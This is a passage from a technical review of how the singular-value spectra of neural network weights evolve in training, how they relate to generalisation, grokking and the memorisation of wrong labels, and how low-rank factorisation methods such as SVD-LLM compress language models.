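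The theory that heavy-tailed weight spectra are a mark of model quality has held up only partly. *Diffract* (2026) follows the spectra of language models with up to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. The matrices start with Marchenko-Pastur spectra, and a power-law tail begins to form in the attention heads after about 20 billion tokens. The MLP spectra stay near the heavy-tailed model, but the fit gets worse with more training and in better models, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. The paper concludes that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. Work on the question continues, for example in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026).

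### Falling rank in four kinds of network

Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values throughout training instead of fitting a curve to the final spectrum. They used four quite different networks:

- VGG-16, a convolutional network, classifying small colour photographs
- a UNet generating images of handwritten digits
- an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, transcribing speech
- a 12-layer transformer predicting Wikipedia text

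They took most of the training settings from earlier work, so that any pattern would reflect ordinary practice.

In all four networks the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and effective rank fell in nearly every matrix, though by different amounts in different layers. The image classifier's spectra changed sharply midway through training, which the researchers attribute to a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Some of the fall in rank may therefore reflect the training schedule more than the data. The strongest directions reached their final orientation earlier than the weaker ones.

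The growth theory predicts this, but the prediction assumes that the layers are aligned. To test the assumption, Yunis and colleagues computed the absolute cosine of the angle between the $j$-th output direction of one layer and the $j$-th input direction of the next. Perfect alignment gives 1, while two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space give about 0.03 on average. The layers were not aligned at the start of training. A weak alignment appeared among the strongest directions soon afterwards and then became more diffuse.

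According to the 2024 paper, the mechanism behind the falling rank "may differ" from the one in the theory. Yunis (2026) says that it does differ in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work. Yunis also acknowledges that directly comparing neighbouring matrices may miss alignment that passes through the nonlinear functions between them. The growth theory correctly predicts the falling rank, but its explanation remains unconfirmed outside linear networks.

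### Deleting the top or bottom half

Yunis and colleagues also tested which directions the networks' performance depended on. At each stage of training, they deleted either the largest or the smallest half of the singular values in every matrix except the last, and measured the loss without retraining. They left the last matrix intact because in some tasks it has so few strong directions that reducing it further distorts the results. With the smallest half deleted, all four networks stayed close to full performance on both training data and validation data (examples held back from training), even though small errors in many layers could have added up. Deleting the largest half did more damage.

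However, the two deletions do not change the weights equally. In a large square matrix of pure noise, the top half of the singular values accounts for about 89% of the sum of squares and the bottom half for 11%. Deleting the top half of an untrained matrix therefore changes it almost three times as much as deleting the bottom half, measured by the Frobenius norm. Training widens this gap. The test shows that a network can do without half of its singular directions, but not that a weak direction matters less than a strong one for the same amount of change to the weights.

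The test is also relevant to memorisation, though Yunis and colleagues did not design it for that. If the weak halves held a large share of what the networks had memorised about their training examples, deleting them should have raised the training loss more than the validation loss. Both losses stayed close to those of the full network. This is only mild evidence against a simple version of the idea that memorised data lies in the weak directions, because the average loss could stay nearly the same even if the network could no longer recite a few hundred passages.

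Yunis and colleagues also tried ordinary pruning, setting the smallest individual weights of the image classifier to zero, and found that this largely preserved the strongest singular directions. Deleting the same number of weights at random in each layer preserved them much less well. Removing small weights therefore acts partly like truncation, which removes weak singular directions, but doesn't require computing an SVD.

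### Stronger weight decay, lower rank

Yunis and colleagues trained each network at four levels of weight decay: 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the image classifier, and 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 for the other three. Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in every case, until it became so strong that the weights collapsed towards zero. In the transformer, very strong weight decay also aligned neighbouring layers, which is the closest any of these networks came to the conditions of the linear theory.

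Networks with moderate weight decay could perform better than networks with none, and some with very strong weight decay still generalised at a much lower rank. According to Yunis, lower rank goes with better generalisation "to a very rough degree", until the rank gets too low and performance collapses. But weight decay shrinks the strong directions as well as the weak ones, so these experiments don't show that lower rank caused the improvement.

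According to the thesis, however, a language model may need some memorisation to predict rare words, in which case a low-rank solution may not exist. Sorting photographs into ten classes may not require any. If this is right, some of what a language model memorises helps it predict text, and removing it would make its predictions worse.

*Spectral Weight Decay* changes the spectrum more directly, with a form of weight decay designed to lower effective rank. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this method cut mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. The model evidently performs almost as well with a much more concentrated spectrum, but the change did not improve generalisation.

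### Larger language models

Yunis and colleagues lacked the resources to train large models, so for the thesis Yunis used copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training, at four sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The singular values in an MLP layer again grew unequally, then shrank as training went on. Neighbouring layers aligned only in the strongest direction, and in the largest model they did so much later.

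Other studies suggest that much of the change in the spectrum comes early. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention matrices drops sharply at the start of training and then levels off. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), the spectra of GPT-2 and Llama-style models came close to their final shape long before the weights came close to their final values. That paper measures closeness by cosine similarity, which can be high even for quite different spectra, because every spectrum is a list of positive numbers in descending order. For example, a completely flat spectrum and one that falls in a straight line to zero have a cosine similarity of 0.87. *Diffract* also reports a later change, at around 100 billion tokens, when the effective rank of a substantial number of matrices became much lower than that of the others.

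If the shape of the spectrum stabilises early in training, so does its effective rank. The model would continue to learn, but what it memorised later would have little effect on the effective rank.

*GRRR* (2026) compares models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters before and after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The weights changed considerably and the models behaved differently, but the singular values hardly changed. A weight matrix can therefore take on new content by rotating its singular vectors. Singular values don't capture this rotation, so spectra alone provide limited evidence about where a network stores memorised data.

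### Grokking and the timing of the fall in rank

Grokking lets researchers watch memorisation and generalisation separately. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks learning tasks such as modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. The network trains on only some of the possible sums and soon gets all of those right, but fails on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it starts getting the rest right.

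Yunis and colleagues reproduced this in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums using strong weight decay. The validation loss dropped at the same time as low-rank structure appeared in the weights. With the same share of the sums but no weight decay, neither happened during the run. With 90% of the sums, the network generalised without weight decay and its effective rank still fell, although many of its singular values stayed above 1. The thesis reports the same timing in a 12-layer MLP that classifies handwritten digits.

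A low-rank solution is unsurprising for modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the trained network represents numbers as a small set of waves, which takes only a few directions. A task with a more complicated rule might need many more directions.

Yunis and colleagues infer from the alignment between layers that the final low-rank solution emerged gradually from the middle of the spectrum. This complicates the picture of general knowledge in strong directions and memorised data in weak ones, because truncating the network before it grokked might have damaged the emerging general solution while leaving much of the memorised one intact. The digit classifier did not show the same upward movement through the spectrum, so that movement may be specific to modular addition.

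Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, found a different order of events on two other tasks, SCAN and Dyck. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it counts the open brackets at each point in a sequence. Xu measured the gap between the two largest singular values of an attention layer's query matrix. On Dyck, the gap started at about 0.03 and was still small when the networks grokked, between steps 600 and 1,400. By step 20,000, one of these networks had a largest singular value of about 1.24 and a second-largest below 0.001. On SCAN, the gap also widened mostly after grokking.

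Xu concludes that on these tasks the gap is a consequence of grokking, produced by weight decay acting on a network that already generalises. In Xu's earlier description of modular arithmetic, the gap opened first. The timing rules out a wide gap as a precondition for grokking on SCAN and Dyck. It is weaker evidence that grokking caused the gap, because the comparison runs had no weight decay and showed neither grokking nor a wide gap. The evidence also comes from only six grokking runs of small networks.

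Xu's result does not directly contradict that of Yunis and colleagues, since a spectral gap and effective rank measure different things. For example, a matrix with two equal singular values and no others has a gap of zero and an effective rank of just 2.

Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, an audit of grokking measurements, disputes that the fall in effective rank coincides with generalisation. Truong trained small MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, continuing long after they had generalised. The effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a vector, kept falling. In the networks that grokked addition fastest, it fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7. The median delay between generalising and nearly reaching the final rank was 17,000 steps for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, about as long as the networks had taken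 to generalise.

The delay depended on the architecture. Truong found that 66% of the total fall in rank was complete when the MLP grokked, and 87% when a simple transformer did. The transformer's figure is closer to what Yunis and colleagues saw in theirs. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the vectors inside a network, reduced it to 25%, so this modest change in design moved most of the fall from before grokking to after it. These percentages come from a few runs each, and Truong's audit follows one matrix, whereas Yunis and colleagues looked at all of them.

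The measured timing of grokking also depends on how it is defined. Xu uses a threshold of 95% test accuracy in one analysis and three consecutive readings of at least 98% in another. For the same Dyck set-up and random seed, the first definition puts grokking at step 600 and the second at step 2,900. Claims that two events coincide need to allow for differences of this size.

### Changing the spectrum to test for cause

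Even if rank fell exactly when a network began to generalise, there would be several possible explanations. The fall in rank might make the network generalise, or generalising might leave many directions unused, so that weight decay can remove them. Training might also produce both effects independently. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the spectrum and measure the effect on generalisation.

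In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors that enter a transformer's output layer rather than its weights. They computed the entropy used in effective rank from the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix, then divided it by its maximum. The result is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. On modular addition, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the networks grokked, with a marked drop on average about 1,000 steps before grokking.

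To keep the entropy from falling, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's vector into each vector during training. This delayed grokking from step 14,360 to step 19,420 on average. When they also forced the overall size of the weights to change as it normally would, the average among the networks that grokked rose to step 22,664. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the growth of the weights, is the main driver of grokking.

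The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Mixing in another example's vector also makes the right answer harder to read off, which could itself delay learning. All ten networks in the basic mixing experiment eventually grokked. Either mixing only postponed the fall in entropy, or the networks generalised without that fall, which would contradict the paper's claim that it is necessary. The paper also reports MLPs whose entropy fell without any grokking, so the fall is not sufficient for grokking.

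The same paper describes more direct evidence on weights from DeMoss and colleagues (2024). They induced grokking by penalising the entropy of each weight matrix's singular values, which lowers effective rank. Lowering the rank therefore seems able to bring on generalisation on these small tasks. In the language model in *Spectral Weight Decay*, however, lower rank slightly raised the validation loss. This contrast suggests that the benefit depends on whether the task has a compact rule for the network to find.

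Many quantities besides rank also change around grokking. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built a detector that uses the probabilities a network assigns to correct answers, not its weights. Its scores distinguished fairly well between runs that grokked and runs that did not, but at the chosen setting it raised false alarms in half of the runs that never grokked. Prakash and Martin used the heavy-tail exponent $\alpha$ to study networks trained for about ten million steps. According to Truong and colleagues, it detected a late collapse in test accuracy that competing measures missed. A low-rank network that generalises at one point may therefore stop generalising later.

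Yunis and colleagues caution that, despite their own result, "high-rank solutions might also generalize". Truong's audit contains what looks like an example. The networks held to the smallest weight size in the experiment levelled off at about 99% accuracy on unseen sums, while the effective rank of their embeddings stayed near 42. Networks that reached 100% typically ended with an effective rank of about 7.5. Truong treats the 99% networks as only partly generalised, but a network that had just memorised its training sums could not come close to that score.

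Weak directions can be necessary even when effective rank is low. Truong cites another study by Xu, of networks that had grokked several tasks at once. Their weights had moved along only a few main paths during training, yet the finished matrices had full rank. Truncating the matrices made the networks fail, so the weak directions were part of the general solution.

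## Experiments with networks trained on wrong labels

Deleting singular directions from a network trained on wrong labels is a more direct test of where the network stores memorised data, because it can fit those labels only by memorising them. The experimenter can count how many of the wrong labels the network still outputs after each deletion.

If an experimenter shuffles 40% of the labels among ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the shuffled labels are still correct, so "40% label noise" means that about 36% of the labels are false. A damaged network that guesses at random will also match the false label about a tenth of the time. Most studies report only accuracy, but *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) proposes measuring how much a network's predictions depend on the training label among images of the same true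 class.

### Which deletions destroy false labels

Staats and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal version 2023) tested their noise model on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They shuffled various shares of the labels, then trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers and a small convolutional network, miniAlexNet. Both networks fitted their training labels perfectly, even when all the labels were random. Shuffling 40% of the labels lowered accuracy on new images from 57.0% to 40.6% for the fully connected network and from 78.5% to 49.8% for miniAlexNet.

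In their first test, Staats and colleagues deleted nothing and compared the entries of each singular vector of a trained matrix with the distribution expected for a large random matrix. For a vector of length $m$, that distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. In the first hidden layer of the fully connected network, trained on true labels, 14.3% of the vectors clearly deviated from it. These vectors belonged to singular values above 2.3, close to the top of the fitted Marchenko-Pastur bulk at about 2.

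This test did not detect the memorised labels. Shuffling 40% of the labels gave the network about 18,000 false labels to memorise, but the results for the strong vectors hardly changed, and whatever stored the false labels looked random in this test.

The second test found a difference. Staats and colleagues set singular values to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy on the training images. In one convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, training accuracy dropped sharply after they had removed about 90% of the singular values if the labels were true, but after only about 30% if the labels were entirely random. The fully connected network showed the same pattern less strongly. Staats and colleagues conclude that the strong directions hold the general rule, the intermediate ones hold the false labels and the weakest hold nothing. The noise model also predicts that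 pruning would remove the false labels before the general rule.

However, the strong directions seem to have kept some knowledge of individual images. The miniAlexNet trained on true labels got 100% of its training images right but only 78.5% of new ones, so about a fifth of its correct training answers probably depended on having seen those images. Training accuracy stayed high until about 90% of the layer's directions had been removed, so the network kept giving these answers. A network may need extra directions mainly for labels that contradict the general rule. The other layers were intact, though, and may have held some of this knowledge.

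The early drop could also occur because the false labels are fragile, rather than because of where they are stored in the weights. If the network gives its memorised answers by a narrower margin, the same amount of damage will flip more of them. Adding random noise as large as the deleted part would test this, but Staats and colleagues do not report such a control.

### Filtering out the false labels

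If false labels are stored in the intermediate directions, deleting them should make the network more accurate on new images. Staats and colleagues used this idea to build a filter that deletes the smaller singular values and reduces the larger ones to undo the inflation caused by noise. The reduction is greatest for singular values just above the edge of the bulk and much smaller for the largest ones.

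They used 2,000 held-out images to decide how much to delete. Working backwards from the last hidden layer to the first, they chose the deletion at each layer that gave the best accuracy on those images, and used the shifted values only where these did better. They skipped the output layer, which has only ten singular values. They used another 8,000 images for the final test.

In a fully connected network trained with 40% label noise, deleting singular values improved accuracy by up to 2.5%, with about 90% of them removed. Deleting and shifting together improved it by up to 6%. The average gain was about 1% at 20% noise and grew with the share of shuffled labels. If these figures are percentage points, deletion alone recovered at most about 15% of the accuracy lost to the 40% noise.

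Whether the filter can separate memorised labels by singular value depends on how the network was trained. Staats and colleagues also trained fully connected networks for 500 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, with a different learning-rate schedule. These networks fitted just as many false labels, but filtering did not improve them, and their accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. Staats and colleagues think the rule and the false labels had become mixed across the spectrum.

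The filter also failed on VGG-19, a large pretrained image classifier. It improved accuracy by 0.3% on the images used for tuning, but not on the test images. Nobody had deliberately falsified VGG-19's training labels, so there may have been little for the filter to remove.

Haink suggests that training barely changes the singular values in the bulk, so they contain only noise, including label noise. That would explain why deleting them does little harm, but not how deleting them could remove false labels, because a direction that training has barely changed cannot hold much of what the network memorised.

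The weakest directions may also hold useful information in other kinds of network. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) worked with pretrained vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image. By their formula, about 89% of the smaller model's singular values were at or below the upper edge of the fitted noise range. Yet deleting small singular values "significantly degraded the network's performance", so they left this step out of their pruning method.

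### Rank with true and random labels

Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 with either true or entirely random labels and compared the spectra of the whole networks. They kept the learning rate constant so that changes in it would not affect the comparison. Both versions reached zero training error. The middle layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. Yunis and colleagues suggest that images in a real class share structure, which the network can capture in a few directions.

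With true labels, neighbouring middle layers stayed aligned throughout training, even without weight decay, but with random labels the alignment appeared and then faded. The growth theory assumes aligned layers, so it may be more accurate for a network learning a real rule than for one memorising arbitrary labels.

In a later study, *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) found that the difference in rank depends on the layer. Loftus trained an MLP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each network fitted both true and shuffled labels. The table shows effective rank as a share of its maximum.

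| Layer | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, input layer | 72% | 61% | 47% |
| Convolutional network, first dense layer | about 98% | 69% | 93% |

The result for the dense layer matches that of Yunis and colleagues, but the MLP's input layer shows the opposite. The studies do not contradict each other outright, because Yunis and colleagues looked at middle layers and Loftus computes effective rank from squared singular values, so a few large values can dominate it.

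In the same input layer, only 6.4% of the squared singular values lay above the noise range after training on true labels, compared with 76% after training on shuffled ones. This counts against the idea that memorised data lies in weak directions, because truncating the shuffled-label matrix at the edge of the noise range would keep 76% of its directions and probably much of what the network had memorised. But Loftus set the noise range from the untrained weights, so part of the 76% may reflect larger weights overall.

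A large number of directions above the noise range does not by itself indicate false labels. When Nishikawa and colleagues trained a fully connected network on true labels only, its first layer had about 50 such directions for MNIST and more than 220 for CIFAR-10. A harder task can evidently lead to more of these directions, even when there is a real rule to learn.

Loftus also tested the heavy-tail exponent $\alpha$ as a detector of wrong labels. Across 21 levels of label noise, $\alpha$ in one MLP layer accounted for 98% of the variation in test accuracy. Across 180 networks trained on true labels with different widths, depths and training settings, it accounted for only 17%. The exponent seems to track the proportion of wrong labels much better than it tracks generalisation.

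### Do false labels need the weak directions?

False labels may take up more directions because each one changes the weights in its own way. To measure this, Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed the last layer's gradient for each training image at each stage of training, then the effective rank of these gradients. The rank rose while the networks memorised false labels and fell once they had fitted them. It peaked at about 29 with clean labels and 97 with 60% label noise. At the peak, 69% to 96% of the 100 images that contributed most to the rank had false labels, depending on the network and dataset.

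Their analysis attributes the rise in effective rank to weak or unused directions, because adding variation along a direction raises effective rank only if that direction has less than a certain share of the total. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and vision transformers. But these directions are in the gradients, not the weights, and the effect fades after memorisation, so the experiment is better evidence of how false labels affect training than of where the finished network stores them.

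Si, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and examined the last layer's weights after training. They let each image carry several labels, and wrongly added or removed each of the 100 possible labels with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, the average image had about ten label errors, yet the weights' strongest singular directions and the classifier's accuracy were almost the same as with clean labels. At higher values of $p$, the strong directions changed too.

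They explain this with a bound on the angle $\theta$ between the strong directions learned from clean and corrupted labels:

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\delta}.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights caused by the wrong labels, and $\delta$ is the gap between the strong singular values and the rest. In the paper's linear model, the upper limit on $\Delta W$ grows with $\sqrt{p}$, so four times as many wrong labels only double it. A rule with clearly separated singular values can therefore withstand many wrong labels.

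Si and colleagues conclude that wrong labels mainly disturb the weak directions, much as Staats and colleagues would expect. But they don't recommend deleting those directions, because they believe these also carry useful information. Their method keeps the strong directions fixed and refits the weak singular values to the training data.

*Spectral Weight Decay* tests whether a network can still memorise when weak directions are harder to keep. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, whereas this method subtracts roughly the same amount from each. Subtracting 0.01 takes 1% off a singular value of 1 but 10% off a value of 0.1. With 60% of the labels random, networks trained on 3,000 MNIST digits were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on new digits than networks with ordinary weight decay, and they memorised fewer of the false labels. For BERT, an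 older language model fine-tuned to classify text, the gain was up to 4.6 points. Forcing these networks towards low rank therefore interfered with memorising more than with learning the rule. The result doesn't show where a network trained in the usual way stores the false labels.

### A vision transformer with 10% false labels

Merullo and colleagues tracked both the false and true labels of mislabelled images. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters for 300 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after giving random labels to 10% of the training images. They then edited the MLPs in the first and last of the model's 12 blocks, without retraining.

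One edit, plain truncation, kept the strongest 5% of the singular directions. The other, their K-FAC edit, kept the weight patterns with the highest estimated curvature, up to 75% of the total. The table's first three columns of figures cover the training images with random labels, and the third can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | False label | True label | Some other label | Accuracy on new images |
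|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 81.6% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 67.0% |
| SVD truncation | 3.5% | 58.9% | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.0% | 71.7% |

Both edits removed nearly all the false answers, and the model then gave the true label in most cases. The unedited model must already have had the general knowledge to classify these images, but the memorised labels overrode it. After the K-FAC edit, the model classified these images almost as well as ones it had never seen.

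Both edits left the same share of false answers, so their side effects are easy to compare. A similar model trained without false labels reached 77.2% accuracy on new images. The false labels had therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Truncation recovered less than 1 of those points, and the K-FAC edit recovered almost 5. This agrees with the curvature argument, which implies that deleting by curvature should do less damage than deleting by singular value. The unedited model's accuracy is slightly uncertain, because another passage of the paper gives it as 68.7%.

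The truncation result does not show that the false labels lay in the weakest directions. These matrices have 768 directions, so keeping 5% leaves about 38. The edit therefore removed intermediate directions along with the weak ones, and the result fits the account of Staats and colleagues just as well. The edit also involved only two blocks, chosen because edits there worked best, so the result does not conflict with the damage that Berlyand and colleagues saw.

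Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly the images activated different directions before any edit. In the last block, ordinary images activated the top tenth of the K-FAC directions more than twice as strongly as images with memorised labels did. The singular directions showed no such difference, even though truncating them removed the false labels just as well. Truncation may have succeeded partly because memorised answers are fragile and deleting 95% of a matrix's directions is a severe edit.

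Merullo and colleagues also trained models that differed only in weight decay, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. Stronger weight decay generally separated memorised from ordinary images more sharply in the K-FAC directions, with a jump at around 0.3, the value used in the main experiment. The trend was similar but weaker in the singular directions. Like those from the over-trained networks of Staats and colleagues, these results suggest that the training recipe partly determines whether memorised labels can be separated.

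### How far a false label resembles a memorised paragraph

A false label contradicts what the network would otherwise predict, whereas a memorised paragraph mostly fits what a language model has learned about grammar, vocabulary and the subject, and differs from the model's ordinary predictions only at some words. Some of what the model needs to recite the paragraph may therefore lie in directions with large singular values. Deleting the directions with small singular values could break the recitation without removing most of the stored material.

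Memorising a false label also takes less information than memorising a passage of text. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, while a 48-token continuation takes about 207 bits if the text has a perplexity of 20 for a model that has not memorised it. The vision transformer also saw each false label 300 times, as often as it saw each true one, whereas a passage in a language model's training data may appear once or thousands of times.

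Human labelling errors fall between random labels and real text in how structured they are. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, who make systematic errors such as confusing cats with dogs. Loftus calibrated a detector on random label noise and applied it to networks trained on these labels. Its estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and 9 points too low when about 40% were. Loftus attributes the underestimate to the pattern in the human errors. A network can partly learn this pattern as a rule, so the errors leave a weaker spectral trace than random labels do. Prose has far more structure than annotation errors, so its trace may be weaker still.

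Exact recitation is also easier to disrupt than a label, because a language model must get all 48 tokens right while a classifier gives only one answer per image. If an edit leaves each token with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the model will recite the whole continuation only about 9% of the time.

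## Compressing language models by low-rank factorisation

Most of the evidence about weak singular directions in large language models comes from engineers trying to make models smaller, rather than from research on memorisation. They store each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and measure how much worse the model becomes. Plain truncation, which drops the directions with the smallest singular values, damages language models so badly that nearly all recent work replaces or repairs it. The replacements delete something other than the weakest singular directions, so their results provide only limited evidence about those directions.

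### Why plain truncation fails

LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Removing 20% of its parameters by plain truncation raises the perplexity to 20,061, and removing 40% raises it to 52,489, according to *Low-Rank Prehab* (Qin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

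Because of the storage threshold, a 20% cut in parameters deletes 60% of the directions in each square attention matrix and about 42% of those in each MLP matrix. The collapse is still hard to reconcile with the result of Yunis and colleagues, whose 12-layer transformer stayed close to full performance without the weaker half of its directions. Size alone does not explain the difference, since larger LLaMA models tolerate truncation better. At a 20% cut, Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20,061 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 946 for 13 billion, 54 for 30 billion and 11 for 65 billion.

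Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, compared the outputs of each layer of LLaMA-7B before and after plain truncation. Even in the first few layers, the new outputs were nearly at right angles to the original ones, so the model fails because truncation removes something essential almost immediately, not because small errors slowly build up.

In *Compressing Transformers* (2023), Yu and Wu gave the standard explanation, which is that features are low-rank but weights are not. A layer's features, or activations, are the vectors it outputs, and they vary mainly along a few directions. The singular values of its weight matrix fall off much more slowly than those of its activations. Cutting the rank therefore discards a lot of information from the weights but little from the activations.

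*Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) compared truncating the weights of LLaMA-7B with truncating its activations, keeping the same number of directions in both cases. At the rank that would remove 20% of the parameters, perplexity was 20,061 with truncated weights and 6.36 with truncated activations. With truncated activations, it rose to 8.85 at 40% and 20.71 at 60%.

These figures are better than a compressed model can achieve this way, because the experiment computes a new SVD for each text the model reads, while a compressed model needs one fixed set of directions for all text. When Wang, Ke and colleagues built such a model, its perplexity at 20% was 8.54. The low rank of activations on a single text is therefore partly specific to that text.

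### Weighting by Fisher information

One remedy is to protect the weights that matter most to the loss. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) introduced Fisher-weighted SVD, or FWSVD, which estimates the importance $F_{ij}$ of each weight as the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to it. Ideally, the low-rank matrix $W'$ would minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,(W_{ij} - W'_{ij})^2.$$

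This problem has no closed-form solution when every entry has its own importance. FWSVD therefore sums the importance of the weights in each row and places the square roots of these sums in a diagonal matrix $D$. It then truncates the SVD of $DW$ and multiplies the result by $D^{-1}$. A row with 100 times the importance of another is scaled up ten times as much, so truncation reproduces it more accurately.

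FWSVD helps, but not nearly enough for LLaMA-7B. Qin and colleagues report a perplexity of 1,727 with 20% of the parameters removed and 18,156 with 40% removed. FWSVD does better on BERT, the much smaller model it was designed for. With 20% removed, BERT's average score on a set of language tasks fell from 0.816 to 0.722 with FWSVD and to 0.588 with plain truncation. FWSVD assigns one number to each row of a matrix, which cannot express which combinations of inputs the matrix receives, and the large models seem to depend heavily on a few of these combinations.

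### Minimising the output error

SVD-LLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, measures the error at the matrix's output. An engineer runs calibration data through the model and records the input vectors of a matrix as the columns of $X$. The aim is to find the matrix $W'$ of rank $r$ that minimises $\lVert WX - W'X \rVert_F^2$. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, set out the derivation:

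1. Compute $C = XX^{\top}$, which records how large the inputs are along each direction and how they vary together. Factor it as $C = SS^{\top}$, where $S$ is triangular.
2. Rewrite the error as $\mathrm{tr}\big[(W-W')\,SS^{\top}(W-W')^{\top}\big] = \lVert WS - W'S \rVert_F^2$.
3. By the Eckart-Young theorem, the best choice for $W'S$ is the truncated SVD of $WS$, written $(WS)_r$.
4. Undo the change of coordinates: $W' = (WS)_r\,S^{-1}$.

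Multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank, so $W'$ still has rank $r$. The squared output error equals the sum of the squared singular values of $WS$ that truncation drops. Abbasi and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C$ so that inverting $S$ is numerically safe. Engineers call this use of $S$ "whitening", because multiplying the inputs by $S^{-1}$ makes them uncorrelated and equally large in every direction.

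A two-by-two example shows what the method deletes. Let $W$ have singular values 2 and 1, each acting on its own input coordinate. Suppose the squares of the two coordinates average 1 and 4 and their product averages 1.6, so they tend to rise and fall together. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad WS = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

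The average squared length of the output is 8. Deleting the weak direction of $W$ loses 4 of this, and deleting the strong one also loses 4. Truncating $WS$, whose squared singular values are 7.2 and 0.8, loses only 0.8. The resulting matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which contains part of both original directions. The difference between $W$ and $W'$ has a Frobenius norm of 1.58, whereas deleting the weak direction would have changed the weights by only 1. SVD-LLM makes the larger change to the weights and the smaller change to the output.

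The output directions of $WS$ are the directions along which the matrix's outputs are largest on the calibration data, because $(WS)(WS)^{\top}$ equals $(WX)(WX)^{\top}$. SVD-LLM keeps the top $r$ of these directions and discards the part of the output that lies along the rest. Apart from subtracting the mean, this is the factorisation of outputs that Yu and Wu had proposed.

For LLaMA-7B compressed with SVD-LLM, Qin and colleagues list WikiText-2 perplexities of 7.94, 13.73 and 66.62 after removing 20%, 40% and 60% of the parameters. The only text the method uses to compress the model is its calibration data, usually 256 passages of WikiText-2 with 2,048 tokens each. Removing 20% of the parameters raises perplexity by 40% on WikiText-2 but more than doubles it, from 7.34 to 15.84, on C4, a broad collection of web pages.

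FWSVD sometimes generalises better than SVD-LLM. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) used each method to remove 10% of the parameters of Mistral-7B, another open model. SVD-LLM had lower perplexity on WikiText-2 (6.46 against 9.47), but FWSVD had lower perplexity on C4 (13.75 against 15.07). The ranking reversed in the same way for Qwen3-8B.

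The dependence on calibration data also affects what these experiments imply about memorisation. Whitening with Wikipedia text may delete a strong singular direction that responds only to the wording of software licences, but will keep a weak one that ordinary prose constantly activates. The compressed model therefore loses the directions that Wikipedia text rarely activates, which are not necessarily the weak ones.

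### Taking account of later layers

Whitening takes no account of what later layers do with an output error. As *IO-SVD* (2026) points out, most methods adapt to a matrix's inputs but not to the model's sensitivity to different output errors. Thoma and colleagues include both with a method named KFAC-SVD, which minimises

$$\big\lVert G^{1/2}(W-W')A^{1/2} \big\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $A$ and $G$ are the K-FAC factors for the inputs and output gradients, which Merullo and colleagues also use. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the SVD-LLM objective. The solution has the same form as before: rescale the matrix on both sides, truncate, and undo the rescaling.

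KFAC-SVD ranks patterns of weights by how much removing them is predicted to raise the loss, and it must reduce a matrix to a fixed rank. The K-FAC edit in the wrong-label experiments ranks patterns by curvature alone and may leave a matrix at full rank.

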